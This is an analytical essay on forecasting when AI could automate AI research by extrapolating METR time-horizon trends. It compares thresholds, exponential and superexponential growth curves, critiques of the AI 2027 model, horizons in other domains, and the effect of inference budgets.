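The lowest threshold in common use is about a month of work. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to 167 hours, one work-month, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That date is for AI that could automate many month-long software tasks, a weaker milestone than automated research. But Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder was nearly as low, at a month and a half with 80% success. An argument for a threshold this low is that people seldom do a year of research in one piece. They divide it into experiments, tools and analyses, and agents that could do each month-long piece could do the whole year's work, provided that someone or something divided it well and caught the mistakes. This argument depends on how much of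 AI research can be divided this way, and a year-long task on METR's scale is by definition one that can't easily be divided.

One reason to set the threshold nearer a work-year, or 2,000 hours, is that the people METR times are new to the code they work on. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents did about as well as would be expected from the contractors' times. At those ratios, a month of work for an insider is between 835 and 3,000 hours on METR's scale. The ratio is probably smaller for long projects, because a contractor who spends months on a project gets to know the code.

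METR's headline horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate. METR points out that when reliability is critical and results are hard to check, some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. If GPT-5's curve holds at that success rate, its 98% horizon is about 119 times shorter than its 50% horizon. An agent with the same curve and a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours would have a 98% horizon of about 17 hours. To complete month-long tasks 98% of the time, it would need a 50% horizon of about 20,000 hours, or ten work-years. These numbers are illustrative, since METR has far too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates. Still, two forecasters who both define their threshold as an AI that can do a month's work could require 50% horizons of 167 hours and 20,000 hours because they want different reliability.

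Lifland's median threshold was ten years even at 80% success. A threshold that high makes sense for someone who thinks benchmark hours greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the best model's 80% horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company. Multiplying a work-month by 133 gives about 22,000 benchmark hours. The factor is rough because Naam converted the 26.7 hours from ECI scores instead of measuring them on tasks.

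One argument against any finite threshold is that very long horizons are poorly defined. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most month-long human projects involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can replace someone who works entirely alone. METR says there is no right answer as to which, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person.

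The other part is that an AI able to do everything people can do would not start to fail at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling would then never reach the threshold, and the forecaster has to assume that growth becomes faster than exponential. METR calls this a good argument. But it applies less clearly to AI that is only as good as the people it replaces, because people fail at long tasks too. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the two suites of longer tasks. METR thinks that many of the failures had nothing to do with the difficulty of the task, so the true rate is probably higher. Even so, an AI that matched those people exactly could have a finite 50% horizon. An AC also only has to be better than a company's engineers at the work the company needs, which may include few decade-long tasks.

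Whatever the threshold, a model's progress towards it in hours does not measure how much research has been automated. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, even if the AI then needs help half as often, because it will probably fail in more complicated ways. Suppose an engineer steps in 20 times during a project, for 10 minutes each time. If a better model needs help only 10 times but each problem takes 15 minutes to fix, the engineer's time falls from 200 minutes to 150, a saving of a quarter. If each problem takes 20 minutes, the engineer saves no time. METR says that estimating the research speed-up from horizons would require records of how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves, on tasks of different lengths and with models of different horizons.

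### From 16 hours to three thresholds

The formula from the first section gives the wait for each threshold, starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours and assuming steady doubling.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 3.4 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 2,000 hours (a work-year) | 7.0 | 49 months | 25 months |
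| 20,000 hours (ten work-years) | 10.3 | 72 months | 37 months |

Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest adds four years at the slower rate and about two at the faster one. Two forecasters can also reach almost the same date while disagreeing about both how fast AI is improving and how good it has to be. One who requires a time horizon of one work-month and expects seven-month doublings would predict automated research in 24 months, and one who requires a work-year and expects 3.6-month doublings would predict it in 25.

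Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour time horizon in November 2026 removes 1.3 doublings from every row. The three thresholds then fall in mid-2027, mid-2028 and mid-2029 at 3.6 months per doubling, and in early 2028, early 2030 and early 2032 at seven months. At the faster rate, the work-month threshold falls about a year before the start of the range that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025.

METR could test the work-month directly by timing people on 160-hour tasks. It pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on one such task would cost $8,000 or more, and METR would have to find programmers willing to take weeks away from their jobs. At the same rate, one attempt at a 2,000-hour task would cost $100,000, and METR typically collects about four attempts per task. One person would need ten years to attempt a 20,000-hour task, which is longer than any wait in the table.

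## Exponential or faster than exponential growth

The table above gives the waits if the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. Some forecasters expect it to grow faster than exponentially, even if AI gives researchers no help. On some such curves the horizon becomes infinite by a definite date, so it passes every finite threshold before then.

### The curve behind *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic considered three curves for the forecast behind *AI 2027*, each starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months. On the exponential curve, the doubling time stays the same. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and on the subexponential curve it takes 10% more. Lifland gave the exponential and superexponential curves a 45% probability each, while Jurkovic gave the exponential curve 50% and the superexponential curve 40%. Both gave the subexponential curve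 10%.

Write D for the length of the first doubling and δ for the fraction of time saved at each later one. The doublings then take D, D(1 − δ), D(1 − δ)² and so on. Adding up this geometric series gives

time for n doublings = D × (1 − (1 − δ)^n) / δ

As n grows, (1 − δ)^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches D/δ. With D = 4.5 months and δ = 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

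Suppose the horizon is 16 hours today. A threshold of 2,000 hours is 6.97 doublings away, and 0.9 to the power 6.97 is 0.48, so the wait is 45 × (1 − 0.48), or 23 months, compared with 31 months under steady doubling. The table gives the wait for other thresholds and values of δ.

| Time saved per doubling (δ) | 2,000 hours | 200,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 31 months | 61 months | never |
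| 5% | 27 months | 45 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 23 months | 34 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 20 months | 27 months | 30 months |

Raising the threshold a hundredfold adds 30 months on the exponential curve but only 11 on the 10% curve. Forecast dates on the superexponential curve therefore depend less on the threshold and more on δ.

The same thing happens with the thresholds that Jurkovic and Lifland chose in 2025. Steady doubling reaches them in late 2028 and spring 2031, while the 10% curve reaches them in August 2027 and April 2028. These dates leave out the forecasters' allowances for cost, speed and AI's help with research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in Lifland's full simulation with median settings, switching from the exponential to the superexponential curve moved the arrival of the superhuman coder from September 2028 to January 2027.

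### The argument for an infinite horizon

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* sets out two common arguments for expecting this kind of growth even without much automation of AI research. One is the infinite-horizon argument from the previous section, which has four steps:

1. There will eventually be an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length.
2. Such an AI has an infinite time horizon.
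3. It will arrive by some finite date.
4. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

The first step is probably correct unless human programmers are already close to the limit of what is possible. The main dispute is whether an AI that is better than people must have an infinite horizon.

*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* argues that an AI's time horizon doesn't become infinite by a finite date, because no complex system is perfectly reliable. Suppose an AI completes million-year tasks 99% of the time. It would complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time, and a typical ten-million-year task should be harder than ten separate million-year tasks. Even if longer tasks were no harder than a series of million-year tasks, the AI's success rate would fall to 50% after 69 in a row. Its 50% horizon would then be 69 million years,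 which is extremely long but finite. Lifland accepted that this was the main argument against an infinite horizon, though he wasn't confident either way.

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that an AI could be superhuman without an infinite horizon, just as chess engines are far better than grandmasters but still can't solve infinitely long puzzles. Someone who programs for a quarter of a 40-year career does ten years of programming, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already outdo any one person.

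Kokotajlo replied with a toy model in which people and AI both make steady progress on a task, but AI starts with a lead and progresses more slowly. The AI's horizon is the point at which people catch up. If the AI starts 10 points ahead and gains half a point per hour while people gain one, people catch up after 20 hours. Now let the AI's rate rise by 0.1 each year:

| Year | AI's gain per hour | People catch up after |
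|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 points | 20 hours |
| 1 | 0.6 points | 25 hours |
| 2 | 0.7 points | 33 hours |
| 3 | 0.8 points | 50 hours |
| 4 | 0.9 points | 100 hours |
| 5 | 1.0 points | never |

In this toy model, which uses invented numbers, the AI improves by the same amount every year, yet its horizon grows faster and faster and becomes infinite in year 5. If the gap between the AI's rate and the human rate halved every year instead, the horizon would double every year forever. The model therefore shows only how an infinite horizon could arise. The commenter also doubted the straight lines, because AI systems usually gain less and less from extra computation on a problem.

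METR's data contain a similar crossing. In Hilton's refit of the original study, the success rates of both people and AI models fall as tasks get longer, but the models' rates fall faster. The fitted curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for people cross at about half an hour, so the model did better on shorter tasks and people did better on longer ones. If a newer model's success rate falls about as slowly as people's, the curves can cross at an almost unlimited task length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports such a crossing at 3.7 million work-years for a later Claude model, which had not automated AI research. An infinite horizon in this sense could arrive long before an AC does, so forecasters who argue from infinite horizons need to say which definition they mean.

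The argument assumes a finite date, so someone who is sure that AI will surpass people by 2035 can conclude that the exponential trend will break before then, but can't use that conclusion as evidence for 2035. The argument also doesn't determine how sharply the curve bends. With a δ of 1%, the horizon becomes infinite after 450 months, or 37.5 years. This curve satisfies all four steps, but it reaches 2,000 hours in 30 months, only one month sooner than steady doubling. Growth can also be faster than exponential without the horizon ever becoming infinite, for example if the number of doublings grows with the square of time.

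The other common argument bears more directly on the shape of the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic think that the step from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Short tasks depend heavily on specialised knowledge, whereas long ones repeatedly use the same skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and catching mistakes. Lifland told Hilton that a person who could work productively for a million years would need no new skills of this kind to work for ten million. With a δ of 10%, the doubling from one month to two takes 63% as long as the doubling from one day to two.

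Hilton is unconvinced that a general skill for long projects exists, because someone still has to combine the parts, and longer projects have more intricate parts. He compares the idea to expecting a chess program to need fewer new skills to go from 3400 to 3500 Elo than from 2400 to 2500. Lifland thinks the comparison fails because 3400 is far above the best human players, while the forecast only concerns AI matching top people. Both rely on intuition. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial on projects of weeks to months, which are longer than almost anything METR has timed.

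### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the *AI 2027* forecast. One complaint was that the date of the infinite horizon, D/δ after the start, doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A reader had changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed δ, one of the most influential numbers in the model, at 10% in every superexponential run.

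To show how much the choice of curve mattered, titotal fitted two superexponential curves with three parameters each to METR's data. The fits were almost equally good, but one curve gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

In a detailed reply in late 2025, the AI Futures Project defended the curve by arguing that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This is a reasonable answer. A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds is 35.8 doublings below 15 minutes, and applying the 10% rule backwards over those doublings gives a first doubling of about 16 years. The infinite horizon would then be 163 years away.

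Under this rule, if the horizon has grown since the last estimate, the doubling time should have shortened too. A forecaster who restarts the curve every year with the same initial doubling time of 4.5 months will always predict an infinite horizon 45 months away.

The project conceded several errors, the most serious in how it modelled AI's growing help with research between 2025 and the superhuman coder. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speed-up minus one, but the code interpolated the speed-up itself. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, the speed-up rises from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway through, the intended method gives 1.87 and the faulty code gave 3.06. It also implied that researchers in 2022 worked more slowly than they would have without AI, as titotal had noticed. Fixing the error moved the median about nine months later.

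The project had circulated a graph to illustrate its forecast, but the graph did not come from the model. The graph's code also mistakenly made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. Lifland agreed to remove one argument for superexponential growth, that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them. Shorter delays make the trend look steeper than it is, so they are a reason to expect slower growth.

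The project defended superexponential growth and said it should have given it a probability above 45%, for the conceptual reasons above. But titotal's criticism that little evidence supported the particular curve still stands, and the project described its choice of formula as highly uncertain.

### What the measurements support

Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2025 that forecasters should put no more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. The trend had steepened in the last year of data, but companies had just begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. A new method improves quickly while companies scale up its computation from a low base, but growth should slow once the method uses a large share of their total computation. Hilton also expected steady doubling on theoretical grounds. Training an AI on tasks twice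 as long should take about twice as much computation, because the AI gets feedback half as often. Exponential growth in computation should therefore produce exponential growth in horizons.

Hilton's rule is to extend an exponential trend, using the last year of data to forecast one year ahead and the last five years to forecast five. He thinks later acceleration is fairly likely once AI speeds up its own development.

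Lifland agreed with most of this and said that the existing data hardly distinguished the two hypotheses. Kokotajlo also leaned against reading the recent speed-up as the start of a superexponential trend. He notes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including some that nobody expects to grow superexponentially, and that more reinforcement learning would explain both speed-ups.

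Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted differently shaped trends to the data and found that they predicted it almost equally well, although their forecasts diverged widely. Small changes in method can also change the shape of the recent trend. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of older models fell by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, which hardly affects a straight line fitted over a long period, but an estimate of δ depends on small differences between recent doublings.

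Fast growth since then doesn't show whether the growth is exponential or superexponential. Lifland and Jurkovic start their curves in March 2025 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of about one hour. After 18 months, the exponential curve reaches 16 hours and the superexponential curve reaches 29. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is above both, although METR measured it on newer tasks. But steady doubling every 3.4 months would also reach 40 hours in 18 months, so a high horizon is evidence for a short doubling time. Only a doubling time that keeps shrinking would be evidence for δ.

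Mathematics may be an exception, and Hilton reconsidered his argument in 2026 because of it. Noam Brown of OpenAI had observed that AI moved from school problems that take a mathematician five seconds to one-minute problems, then ten-minute problems, then the 100-minute problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, at about one step a year. At that rate AI would have reached 15-hour problems in 2026. Instead it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that carry a million-dollar reward. Hilton wrote that a careful study confirming the apparent break in the trend would be substantial evidence against his argument.

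A commenter replied that Brown's dates mixed different success rates. At a fixed success rate of about 83%, AI reached the one-minute problems in September 2024, the ten-minute ones in December and the olympiad in July 2025, so its time horizon grew tenfold every five months on average. At that pace, the horizon would reach about 1,700 hours by October 2026, and Hilton says some mathematicians routinely spend thousands of hours on a single problem. Steady exponential growth might therefore explain most of the surprise. The comparison is loose, because people hear about the famous problems that AI solves but seldom about those it doesn't.

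### How one parameter moves the date from 2028 to 2049

The AI Futures Model replaces calendar time with effective compute. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute as the one before, and the project calls d the "doubling difficulty growth factor". If d is 1, every doubling takes the same number of OOMs, and any value below 1 gives superexponential growth. *AI 2027* used the equivalent of 0.9, and the project's median for the new model was 0.92.

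METR found that the factor d could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The range is wide partly because the threshold is far away. Lifland set it at about 125 years of work, according to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog. That is 19 doublings from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all 19 take 86 months at a steady pace and 45 months if each takes 8% less time than the last. Compute growth also slows in the model, so later doublings take more calendar time, and with steady doubling more of the doublings fall in the slow years.

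The starting growth rate also affects the forecast date. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's settings gave a median of 2029 for the AC, and switching to an exponential trend delayed it to 2034. The exponential trend gave 2030 with a doubling time of about four months, which fitted the most recent models, so most of the five-year delay disappears if recent growth continues.

Kokotajlo doubted that it made sense to change d and leave the other settings alone. Someone who expects steady doubling probably has a different idea of what a long horizon means, and may not think an AC needs 125 years. Two forecasters who each chose settings that fit together would therefore disagree by less than the gap between 2028 and 2049. Even so, METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that there is little data on d, so forecasters have to choose it largely by judgement.

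### Whether every doubling is an equal step

The choice between exponential and superexponential growth assumes that a doubling means the same thing anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian, who found that some doublings are easier than others, studied 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models. METR's usual fit assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that the data can bend:

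log-odds of success = α − β × f(log2 t)

Here t is the time a task takes people, f converts that time into difficulty for AI, α is the ability of a particular model, and β is the same for all models. As in METR's formula, the 50% horizon is the task length t at which the right-hand side equals zero. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, part of which is shared with related tasks, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

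The team fitted the curves to some groups of tasks and tested them on the rest. Both versions predicted success better than METR's approach on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the fits were nearly identical for the strongest models.

The difference comes from the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where f is almost flat and a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. Suppose ability rises steadily and the horizon normally doubles every four months. At that rate, going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, or about 16 months. If f rises only a quarter as steeply in that range, the same increase takes about four months. The horizon would appear to accelerate and then slow down, even though the models were improving at a constant rate.

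METR's published trend seems mostly unaffected by this distortion. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates, the rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Because METR fits a straight line across all the tasks, its figures follow ability more closely than they do true horizons. The flat stretch is therefore a poor explanation for the recent speed-up in METR's own plot. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth that METR observed.

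Their method does offer a clearer way to state Lifland's argument about long tasks. If ability rises steadily and f becomes 10% less steep with every doubling of task length, the horizon follows exactly the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*. The total difficulty then has a ceiling, and an AI whose ability passes it can complete tasks of any length.

The existing tasks are a weak test of this. If the flattening had already begun at 30 minutes, f would be about half as steep at 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian find that f is close to a straight line outside the flat stretch, which counts somewhat against a δ of 10% at those lengths. But METR has few long tasks, and flattening that begins at weeks or months wouldn't show up in them. Nguyen and Fithian warn that f could become flat or steep again beyond the current range, and a steep stretch would slow the horizon's growth.

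Such a stretch matters to a forecaster whose threshold is 2,000 hours, even if it is only a property of the scale, because the horizon would still reach 2,000 hours earlier or later than the straight line predicts. It would be a mistake to measure the doubling time on a flat stretch and assume it holds beyond that stretch. Plotting ability alongside the horizon would help catch this mistake, since steady gains in ability during a burst of doublings would suggest that the tasks caused the burst.

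## Which kind of task the trend is measured on

The 228 tasks in those fits are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI researchers also need research taste. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so the software trend can give a date for automated AI research only if AI's other research skills keep up with its coding.

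### Horizons outside software

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) compares METR's software trend with results from nine existing benchmarks, which range from science questions and mathematics contests to computer use, driving and robotics. METR mostly used published scores. It used the same kind of logistic curve as in its original study and added a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

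Some benchmarks publish scores for each task or each level of difficulty, which is enough to estimate both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For benchmarks that publish only an overall percentage, METR assumed the average steepness from its software tasks, where doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score.

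This shortcut can produce large errors when a score is high. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people ten minutes and an AI completes 95% of them, so its odds of success are 19 to 1. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a factor of 1.8, they become even after 4.9 doublings, and the horizon is about five hours. If the true factor is 3.3, they become even after 2.5 doublings, and the horizon is 55 minutes. METR found that the shortcut overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini in this way on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

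The human times are also rough estimates. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his own practice for job interviews. For a school mathematics benchmark, he timed himself on 28 questions.

In early 2025, horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of this group. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test whether an AI can operate a computer or use websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled about as fast, so computer use was roughly two years behind.

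The time horizon grew most slowly for Tesla's driving software, doubling about every 20 months. METR treated an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at a one-hour task. The horizon grew fastest on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, where it doubled about every three months. It did not clearly grow more slowly than exponentially in any domain.

These benchmarks probably make AI look more capable than it is. Benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. METR also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve.

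In some domains, the length of a task is a weak predictor of its difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But this doesn't mean the model could do 1,000 minutes of work, because a question about a long video may take no more steps to answer than a question about a short one. METR thinks length predicts difficulty best when a longer task has more steps that can each go wrong. It left out benchmarks where, for most models, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

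Researchers have since measured horizons in cybersecurity several times. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that the best models in June 2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and that this horizon was doubling about every five months. In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

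A forecaster should take the slope from within one study, because the two studies used different tasks and test conditions. A line from six minutes in one study to three hours in the other would show five doublings in about eight months, or one every seven weeks, which is much faster than the trend in either study.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks, nearly four times its horizon in the Lyptus study. Some of that gap may come from Lyptus's limit on how much text the models could process. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex under the normal limit and 10.5 hours when it retried its failed tasks under a larger one.

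The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cybersecurity time horizons at 80% success, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software data. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks of eight hours or more, so AISI's tasks can no longer measure the upper limit of that model's horizon.

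### Lower levels and slower slopes

If two domains have the same doubling time but one has shorter horizons, the weaker domain is behind by a fixed number of months. For a horizon 50 times shorter and a doubling time of four months, the delay is

4 × log2(50) = 22.6 months

The threshold doesn't appear in this formula, so the delay is the same for a work-month as for a work-year.

A slower slope causes a delay that grows with the distance to the threshold. Suppose two domains both have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, but one doubles every 8 months and the other every 4.7, as in AISI's two estimates. For a threshold of 2,000 hours, the slower domain arrives later by

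(8 − 4.7) × log2(2,000 / 16) = 23 months

For a threshold of 20,000 hours, the delay is 34 months.

Errors in measuring how long people take on tasks mostly raise or lower the whole trend line. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or less than five months of progress at four months per doubling. But if some skill needed for research improved as slowly as Tesla's driving software, its horizon would take more than 11 years to grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours.

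### Tasks that are hard to check

The usual explanation for AI's uneven abilities is that some work is easier to check. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when it succeeds at a task, which works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Redwood Research's 20-fold gap between easily checked software tasks and METR's suite fits this explanation. The effect is harder to detect within METR's suite, partly because a computer can score nearly all of the tasks.

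In one judgment task in METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results measure quality, so they don't give a time horizon. A success rate of zero also doesn't show how close the models are to succeeding, and one round of tests can't show how fast they are improving.

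*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that judgment will improve slowly. On this view, research taste has very long feedback loops, because even peer reviewers often can't tell how important an idea will turn out to be, and companies can't get around the problem by having other models grade the ideas or by simulating research.

Computer use, an apparent counterexample, started far behind software and improved about as fast, but this progress is weak evidence of how fast AI will learn to choose good research questions. A program can check whether an AI changed the right setting or saved the right file, and people do these tasks quickly. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives a median of about 112 seconds for OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark on which the best AI systems in 2025 scored a little over 40%. The OSWorld paper traced more than three-quarters of the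 failures it sampled to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR said in 2025 that it had too little data on domains with short horizons to know whether they would catch up or stagnate.

### Choosing an anchor for research automation

The trend can be measured on software tasks, which are closer to AI researchers' daily work than any other tasks measured over several years. But passing a test doesn't mean the job is finished. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed a sample of 15 attempts by hand and found none that a project could accept without changes.

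Data from inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons on real work. When researchers give OpenAI's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours, compared with 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half.

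Naam compared the same models on both kinds of work at 80% success. Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay the date by about 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, the software trend overstates both how long horizons are on real research and how fast they are growing.

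The gap may be smaller than this. Critics of Naam's comparison pointed out that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. If 15% are, an AI needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as they do on METR's software tasks, that alone makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. Researchers may also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Four months of data from one company are not enough to rule this out.

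Another option is to measure the trend on whichever skill needed for research AI is slowest to master. When AI takes over part of the work, people spend more of their time on the rest, and OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks. AI can master similar-looking skills many years apart. Computers surpassed the best people at chess in 1997 but at Go only in 2016. At OpenAI, agents write much of the code and monitor experiments, but high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of their output.

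The predicted bottleneck hasn't appeared so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding progress about twice as fast as before and no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But by Kwa's formula, research can go ten times as fast even if people still do a tenth of the work, so a bottleneck of that size would be hard to notice when speed has only doubled.

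The third answer is to measure the trend on a weighted mix of skills, since people can do what AI can't. Suppose coding and running experiments take 80% of researchers' time and judgment takes 20%. AI's 50% horizon is 16 hours on coding and experiments and 50 times shorter on judgment, and both double every four months. The mix averages the logarithms of the two horizons, weighted by those shares. The table shows when each anchor reaches 2,000 hours.

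| Anchor | Wait | Coding horizon then | Judgment horizon then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | 28 months | 2,000 hours | 40 hours |
| Weighted mix | 32 months | 4,400 hours | 87 hours |
| Slowest skill | 50 months | 100,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

When the mix reaches its threshold, AI still has a judgment horizon of about two working weeks. In an average, extra coding ability makes up for missing judgment, which may not be true in real projects. The weights also go out of date once AI does the coding, because people will then spend nearly all their time on judgment.

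Still, the slowest-skill date is probably too late if the trends leave out AI's own help with research. By month 28 in this example, AI does 80% of the work, and Kwa's formula gives a fivefold speed-up. If progress depended only on labour, the judgment horizon would reach the threshold in another 4.5 months instead of 22.6. That is month 32, the same date as for the mix. In practice the gain would be smaller, because experiments also need computing power and more research effort may not improve judgment much.

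The best kind of task to measure depends on the milestone. Software tasks suit an Automated Coder, which only has to do the coding, with an allowance for the gap between benchmarks and real work. A weighted mix of tasks suits forecasts of how much AI speeds up researchers who still do part of the work themselves. The slowest skill is a better guide for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also needs research taste. But nobody has measured a time horizon for research judgment, and the 50-fold gap in the example comes from computer use.

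## How much computation the agent is allowed to spend

A time horizon also depends on the agent's inference budget, which is the computation, tokens or money it may use on a task. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the horizon doubles every four months, that sevenfold increase equals about 11 months of progress.

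### What makes up the budget

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time the task takes people. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If an hour-long task takes 3 million tokens, a 40-hour task would take 40 to 120 million. AISI's own round figure for a week of work is higher, in the billions. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens succeeded at one AISI test, a simulated network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into.

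The number of attempts also affects the measured horizon. METR's horizons describe a single attempt, averaged over several runs. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon is about 2.3 times shorter if four attempts must all succeed. Counting a task as done when any one of four attempts succeeds lengthens the horizon, but by less than if the attempts were independent, and someone has to recognise which attempt worked. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third, so extra attempts help only on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on those, four attempts produce at least one success on 65% of all the tasks near its horizon, compared with 94% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance.

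Two settings affect how well an agent uses its tokens. Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning a model writes before it acts. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and manages the run, including what happens when the record of earlier steps grows too long for the model to read. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise its earlier work at that point and carry on. Without a method like this, a limit of 30 million tokens may be no better than a much smaller one.

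### Where a larger budget helps

McFadyen and colleagues, mostly at AISI, raised the token limits on five public benchmarks well above their usual levels and averaged the gains across six models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
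| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
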